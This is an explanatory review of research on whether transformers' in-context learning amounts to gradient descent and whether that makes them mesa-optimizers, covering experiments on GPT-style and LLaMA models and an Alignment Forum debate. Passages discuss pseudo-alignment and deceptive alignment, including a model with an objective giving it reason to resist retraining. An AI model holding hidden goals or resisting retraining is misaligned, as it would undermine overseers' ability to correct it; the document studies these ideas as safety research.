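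Dai and colleagues also compared in-context learning and fine-tuning experimentally, in GPT-style models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights on six text-classification datasets. To make the comparison fair, they fine-tuned only the weights that produce keys and values, on the same examples in the same order and format, with one step per example. They then listed similarities that follow from this setup. Both processes used the same training information, handled the examples in the same order and acted on attention.

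Their measurements were more informative. On average, in-context learning correctly answered over 85% of the questions that fine-tuning got right and the unaided model got wrong. This partly reflects how accurate in-context learning was overall. On the sentiment dataset SST2, the smaller model answered 92.7% of all questions correctly with examples in its input, so it is not surprising that it answered 91.8% of those that fine-tuning had corrected. Fine-tuning had raised accuracy there only from 70.5% to 73.9%. On SST5, another sentiment dataset, in-context learning got 66.7% of the corrected questions right, well above its 45.0% accuracy on all questions, though the corrected questions may simply have been easier.

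The researchers also measured how closely the two methods' changes to the attention layers' outputs matched in direction, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The average was 0.19 for the smaller model and 0.23 for the larger, compared with almost exactly 0 for random changes. Both averages are clearly above chance but far below what two versions of the same algorithm should produce.

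*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) found that even this similarity was partly an artefact of the measurement method. Dai and colleagues had scaled every output to the same length before subtracting the output without examples. When the changes are large, this leaves part of the original output in both differences, and Deutch and colleagues calculated that two unrelated random changes could score 0.25. Without the scaling, the smaller model's average fell from 0.19 to 0.10.

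They then ran the same comparison on untrained models, which cannot learn in context. On SST2, the untrained model scored 0.09 and the trained one 0.05, and across the datasets untrained models scored about as well as trained ones. Since training did not produce the similarity this measure detects, the measure cannot be evidence of a learned optimizer. A second measure, based on changes in attention scores, supported the claim better, with the trained model scoring higher on three of five datasets.

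Deutch and colleagues also pointed to a structural difference between in-context learning and fine-tuning. In a forward pass, each layer depends only on the layers before it. Fine-tuning computes the error at the end of the network and sends it backwards, so the change to an early layer depends on later ones. When they tried a version of gradient descent in which each layer makes its own prediction and learns from its own error, the average similarity rose from 0.10 to 0.17, which is still low.

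### Tests on LLaMA-7B

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, separated two claims that researchers had often conflated. The first is that, for a given task, some transformer weights exist that carry out gradient descent on the examples. The second is that pretraining on ordinary text produces such weights. The results from small transformers establish only that suitable weights exist for some tasks. Shen and colleagues stated the second claim for any pretrained model and any well-defined task, and admitted that this might be too strong.

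One of their arguments is that real models' weights are not sparse enough to fit the original construction, in which the key and query matrices are almost entirely zeros. At the size of LLaMA-7B, an open language model with 7 billion weights, more than 99.99% of the entries in these matrices would have to be zero, and the real matrices are much less sparse. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because attention depends only on the dot products between keys and queries. Applying the same rotation to both leaves the dot products unchanged but fills the matrices with nonzero numbers, so a model could run the constructed algorithm with dense weights. It could also run the algorithm in only a few of its heads, which an average over layers would hide.

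Shen and colleagues ran a better test by changing the order of the examples. Gradient descent on a batch adds up the errors from all the examples, so their order makes no difference. The researchers gave LLaMA-7B eight examples from AGNews, a news-classification dataset, in ten different orders and measured how much its output probabilities varied. The probabilities varied far more than they did after fine-tuning, even with fine-tuning methods that process examples one at a time and so depend somewhat on order.

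This rules out an exact match with batch gradient descent, but not every form of in-context optimization. In a transformer that reads from left to right, early positions cannot use later examples, so the output of a stack of gradient-descent layers depends on the order of the examples. A mesa-layer that forgets old data is also sensitive to order. Token binding also makes order matter, because reordering the examples changes which answer sits next to which question, and therefore which spurious pairs the model forms.

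Shen and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on one to eight examples for 200 passes, then compared its ten most probable next tokens with those of the original model given the same examples in its input. The two lists overlapped less than the lists the original model produced when the examples were reordered. In-context learning was usually more accurate. On AGNews, fine-tuning on eight examples gave 42% accuracy, and it took 512 examples to reach 69%. But 200 passes over so few examples can easily cause overfitting, so this comparison tests a very different procedure from a few gradient steps within one forward pass.

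A defender of the small-model account can make the more basic reply that fine-tuning changes the model's own weights, using gradients that pass through the whole network, while gradient descent in the small transformers acted only on the in-context model Φ. Deutch and colleagues drew this distinction themselves and aimed their criticism at the claim about fine-tuning. Shen and colleagues tried to test for gradient descent on a hidden model by fine-tuning only the value weights of a single layer as a stand-in for it, and again found a gap. But those weights are not Φ, and Shen and colleagues acknowledged that they could not search every part of the network where such a model might be.

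The reply protects the hypothesis but makes it harder to test. In the synthetic experiments, researchers generated the inputs and targets themselves, so they could calculate what Φ should be and look for signs of it. For a list of countries and capitals, researchers would first have to find which activations serve as inputs and targets, then show that altering them changes the prediction in the way it would under least squares or gradient descent. None of these studies of pretrained models attempted that.

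Shen and colleagues suspected that the model only recognizes a familiar task, as nostalgebraist had argued about GPT-3. That would explain why eight examples in the input can help more than fine-tuning on hundreds. But a small model learned in context could also do well with eight examples if pretraining had already produced activations that separate sports news from business news, because it would have very little left to fit.

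## 2022 to 2026: is it an inner optimizer with its own objective?

One-layer linear transformers are the best place to ask whether in-context gradient descent is mesa-optimization in the 2019 sense, because there is little doubt about what they compute in context. For language models, that is still an open question. The argument began on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, where Lawrence Chan summarized the 2022 paper in *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*. David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher who posts as davidad, called the paper "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice" and said people skimming the summary could easily overlook this. Chan added the remark to the post, but thought earlier experiments with learned reinforcement-learning algorithms had also shown mesa-optimization, and was more interested in the mechanism.

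### The forum debate

One reply accepted that the networks performed optimization but denied that it was the worrying kind. Much of the concern about optimizers is that power and resources help with almost any goal, so a capable optimizer has reason to seek them. That reasoning applies only if the objective scores outputs by their consequences in the real world, and the networks in the 2022 paper only fit data. The commenter later gave the example of a network containing something that minimizes (x² − 2)², which would be an optimizer but could only find a square root of 2.

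Another commenter answered that the 2019 definition requires a search and a represented objective, with no condition about power or consequences. If only power-seeking systems counted, ordinary gradient descent on a network's weights would not be an optimizer either. The first commenter disputed only the definition's usefulness for identifying dangerous systems, since most functions are safe to optimize.

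The two sides therefore agreed about what the networks do. On the safety argument, a commenter added that the result counters the view that training would not favour an internal optimization algorithm at all, but not the view that training will favour optimizers whose only objective is accurate prediction. The commenter expected researchers to find that Decision Transformers, which learn from records of actions and rewards, contain optimizers that weigh consequences, but knew of no such finding yet.

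nostalgebraist made a deeper objection, that the networks don't meet the 2019 definition in the first place. A program that can differentiate any function is different from a program that computes one fixed function that happens to be a derivative. A calculator key that doubles numbers gives the derivative of x², but it can't do calculus. In the same way, the trained layer computes a gradient step for squared error and has no machinery for any other loss.

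Suppose, for instance, that the prompt contains three examples, each with input 1, and their targets are 1, 1 and 4. The model with the smallest squared error predicts the mean, 2, while the model with the smallest absolute error predicts the median, 1. A gradient step on absolute error uses only the sign of each error, not its size. Nothing in the prompt can make the linear layer switch to that rule, so it always moves toward 2 and is not what nostalgebraist calls "retargetable".

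Without some such requirement, nostalgebraist argued, calling a program an optimizer is vacuous, because one can always invent a function that the program's behavior maximizes. The 2019 paper excluded bottle caps for much the same reason. The objection also matters for language models, because a mechanism with a fixed objective can't explain in-context learning if that learning includes working out the objective from the prompt. *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space* raises the same difficulty, asking how a GPT model would determine a loss from a prompt in ordinary language.

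Chan found the requirement sensible but hard to apply. If a prompt could switch a circuit between minimizing absolute error, squared error and the largest single error, that would look like retargeting. The case is less clear if no prompt could do it but changing one number inside the network could. Chan suspected that there is no clear cutoff for how much of a circuit can change before it becomes a different circuit, just as there is none for what counts as an "agent".

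Retargetability seems to come in degrees. *What's General-Purpose Search* calls a search process retargetable if it accepts any problem or goal from a fairly wide class, which need not include every problem. The linear layer accepts a narrow class. The location of the squared-error minimum depends on the data in each sequence, so a user can steer the layer toward any linear rule by choosing the examples, but cannot replace squared error with another criterion.

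Chan also pointed to a paper on goal misgeneralization by Shah and colleagues, which counts a network as capable of a task if it can be tuned to do the task well with little training compared with learning it from scratch. Researchers could apply this test to Chan's puzzle by comparing the training needed to switch a network from squared to absolute error with the training needed to build a new network for absolute error. If switching took much less training, that would mean most of the original network's machinery carries over.

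### The 2019 definition, clause by clause

The first requirement is an internal search, and a single gradient step barely qualifies. The layer starts from a fixed model and computes one improved prediction, without comparing it to any alternatives. Several steps are closer to a search, because each one measures the error of the current candidate and moves to a better one. This should count as a search by Hubinger and colleagues' standard, since their base optimizer works in the same way.

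The algorithm that von Oswald and colleagues proposed for deep transformers is less straightforward, because its layers refine the preconditioned input and not the in-context model Φ. For the sequence 4, 2, 1, they look for the number x that satisfies 20x = 1. A standard method, called Richardson iteration, repeats

x ← x − α(20x − 1)

where α sets the size of the correction. With α = 0.04 and a start at x = 1, the next values are 0.24, 0.088 and 0.058, approaching 0.05. The final gradient step multiplies by 10, so these values correspond to predictions of 2.4, 0.88 and 0.58, approaching the correct 0.5. This is a series of candidate outputs, each corrected by a measured error, and it seems fair to call it a search. But the evidence that trained softmax transformers run this particular loop is indirect.

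An exact solution is harder to classify. The original mesa-layer calculates its answer from a formula without trying any candidates, while MesaNet improves a guess until it is accurate enough. On a strict reading, MesaNet searches and the original layer doesn't. Given the same keys, values and penalty, the two produce almost the same output on every input, including inputs unlike any in training. Hubinger cared about internals because systems that behave alike in training may behave differently later. These two layers would still behave alike, so whether a layer searches makes no difference to safety in this case.

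An explicitly represented objective is the requirement that the networks meet least well. Von Oswald and colleagues probed for the next element and the preconditioned input, not for the value of L_t, and their theory doesn't need the network to compute that value. A one-step layer that starts from Φ = 0 doesn't compute errors either, because its attention values are the targets. The squared error appears only in the form of the update. The software that trains neural networks also needs only the gradient of the loss, not its value, but it derives that gradient from a formula that a programmer can replace. The trained layer contains no such formula.

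The remaining clause, that training must have produced the optimizer, is the easiest to satisfy, because nobody wrote gradient descent into the ordinary transformers' weights. Von Oswald and colleagues had this clause in mind when they chose the word "mesa-optimizer". They wrote that it emphasizes that the mechanism is "acquired through training, as opposed to being inherent to the model", and they offered their networks as a toy model for the 2019 theory. Used this way, the word describes where an optimizer came from and implies little about its goals.

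By the same standard, the mesa-layer is not a mesa-optimizer, despite its name, because engineers chose its least-squares objective and the method for solving it. Training still sets the weights that produce the keys and values, so the engineers don't choose which inputs and targets the layer fits. The layer is therefore a designed optimizer with a partly learned objective. The 2019 term doesn't cover this combination, but one can still ask whether the learned part matches what the designers wanted.

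### When the two objectives disagree

If the small transformers do have a mesa-objective, it is L_t, the squared error of Φ on the earlier part of the current sequence. In training, reducing L_t usually also reduced the base objective's loss, because each sequence followed a single rule and a model that fitted the earlier part usually predicted the next element well. This need not hold for other kinds of sequences.

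In von Oswald and colleagues' training sequences, each element depends on the one before. The regression test that produced early ascent instead alternated random inputs x_i with answers y_i = W*x_i, so each answer was unrelated to the next input. Token binding still paired each answer with the next input, which added n − 1 spurious pairs to the n correct ones.

Even one spurious pair can make the prediction much worse. Suppose the rule is to triple a number and the input so far is 1, 3, 2. The correct pair, 1→3, gives Φ = 3 and a prediction of 6. Adding the spurious pair 3→2 changes the least-squares estimate of Φ to (1·3 + 3·2)/(1 + 9) = 0.9 and the prediction to 1.8.

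More examples reduce the problem but never eliminate it. The spurious pairs make up about half the data and link random, unrelated vectors, so with more examples they average out to no relationship. For the orthogonal matrices in this test, least squares on all the pairs therefore approaches ½W*, whose predictions point in the right direction but are half as long as they should be. The separator token reduced the transformer's errors, and a second tuned token at the start of the sequence further reduced the early errors.

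This fits the definition of pseudo-alignment, though von Oswald and colleagues don't make the comparison. Fitting neighbouring pairs helped achieve the base objective on the training data but no longer did on new data. The network kept reducing its own measure of error, even though part of that error now came from pairs unrelated to the task. Similarly, the agent that learned to seek red things keeps seeking them in a maze with blue doors.

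An ordinary failure to generalize explains the result just as well, though. The network treats every element as a linear function of the one before, which was true in training but is false here. Least squares makes the same mistake on the same data, and a statistician would say that it uses the wrong model, not that it has the wrong goal. The maze agent may see where the doors are and still head for something red, whereas the transformer's error comes largely from missing information, since a token that marks where each example ends removes much of it. "Failure to generalize" is therefore the better description. The case is still useful because the mesa-objective is known exactly, so anyone could have calculated the halved predictions before running the test. Nobody can write down a language model's mesa-objective and make such a forecast.

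L_t also does not extend beyond a single weight update, whereas deceptive alignment would require an objective that does. It covers only the elements of the current sequence, and the network builds a new Φ for the next one. Changing the weights would not interfere with anything L_t measures, so minimizing it gives a network no reason to resist retraining.

### What changes in the 2019 argument

The results matter most to people who doubted that networks would learn to optimize at all. *Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk* gives a detailed case for that doubt. Optimization algorithms are loops that propose a candidate, score it and try again. A programmer can write a loop once and run it any number of times, but a transformer uses each weight only once in a forward pass, so it needs a separate copy of the instructions for every repetition. The essay argues that gradient descent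 is unlikely to assemble these copies, because each would be of little use without the others. If this is right, the 2019 argument that training favours search because search is compact does not apply to transformers.

The author discovered the 2022 paper after drafting this argument and has given conflicting assessments of how much it weakens the argument. In the comments, the author conceded that learning an internal optimizer is not prohibitively difficult, but in the essay's opening note, the author dismisses the finding as a "weird variant on gradient descent" in simplified one-layer transformers trained on very particular problems.

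The multi-layer experiments support the concession. Two-layer linear models learned weights that matched repeated steps of GD++, and deeper models predicted better with each added layer. A commenter on the essay explained how training could produce multiple steps. If a single optimization step lowers the loss, training will reinforce it whether or not other layers do anything similar, so gradient descent can add the steps one at a time.

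Another comment suggests why the finding may not extend much further. Self-attention is close to a gradient step before any training, because it already multiplies values by key-query products and adds them up. Training only has to supply suitable keys, values and queries. Algorithms further from what attention computes could still be very hard to learn. To search over plans, for example, a network would need to predict each plan's results and compare them, and the attention formula provides neither step. The small transformers therefore refute the claim that networks won't learn optimization, but they are weak evidence about how easily networks learn other kinds of optimization.

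They provide even less evidence about which objectives training favours. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still raises the 2019 worry in its original form, noting that a mesa-optimizer's objective and the training loss only have to agree on the training data. In von Oswald and colleagues' tasks, the two had little room to differ, since good prediction required fitting the data. A closer equivalent of the maze would be to train networks on sequences that follow a linear rule exactly. With enough data, minimizing squared error and minimizing absolute error would then give the same model, and training could favour either criterion. Adding one wildly wrong element at test time would reveal which one the network had learned.

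Game-playing networks provide more direct evidence of search for outcomes. In the puzzle Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a recurrent network with no built-in planner learned to form plans in its activations, and that altering the plans changed its moves. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how such a network plans. It extends paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and when a path hits an obstacle, it deletes the last few steps so that another path can replace them. Editing the activations that store the boxes' paths made the network choose a different move in 86% of cases. Recurrent networks reuse their weights at every step, so the objection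 about loops doesn't apply to them. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extends earlier evidence of look-ahead in a chess network to longer plans and alternative moves. The evidence from language models is weaker. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) found information about future tokens in the activations of Llama and Qwen models, but much less of it for tokens further ahead. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that such information need not come from planning, because a probe could also predict the future tokens of a model that just writes 0, 2, 4, 6. To count as planning in that paper, a representation of a later word must cause both the word and the text leading up to it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) similarly distinguishes information that is present from information the model uses.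 The Sokoban network comes much closer to the 2019 definition than any of the in-context learners, but its plans served the goal its training rewarded, so it doesn't show that training produces planners with goals of their own.
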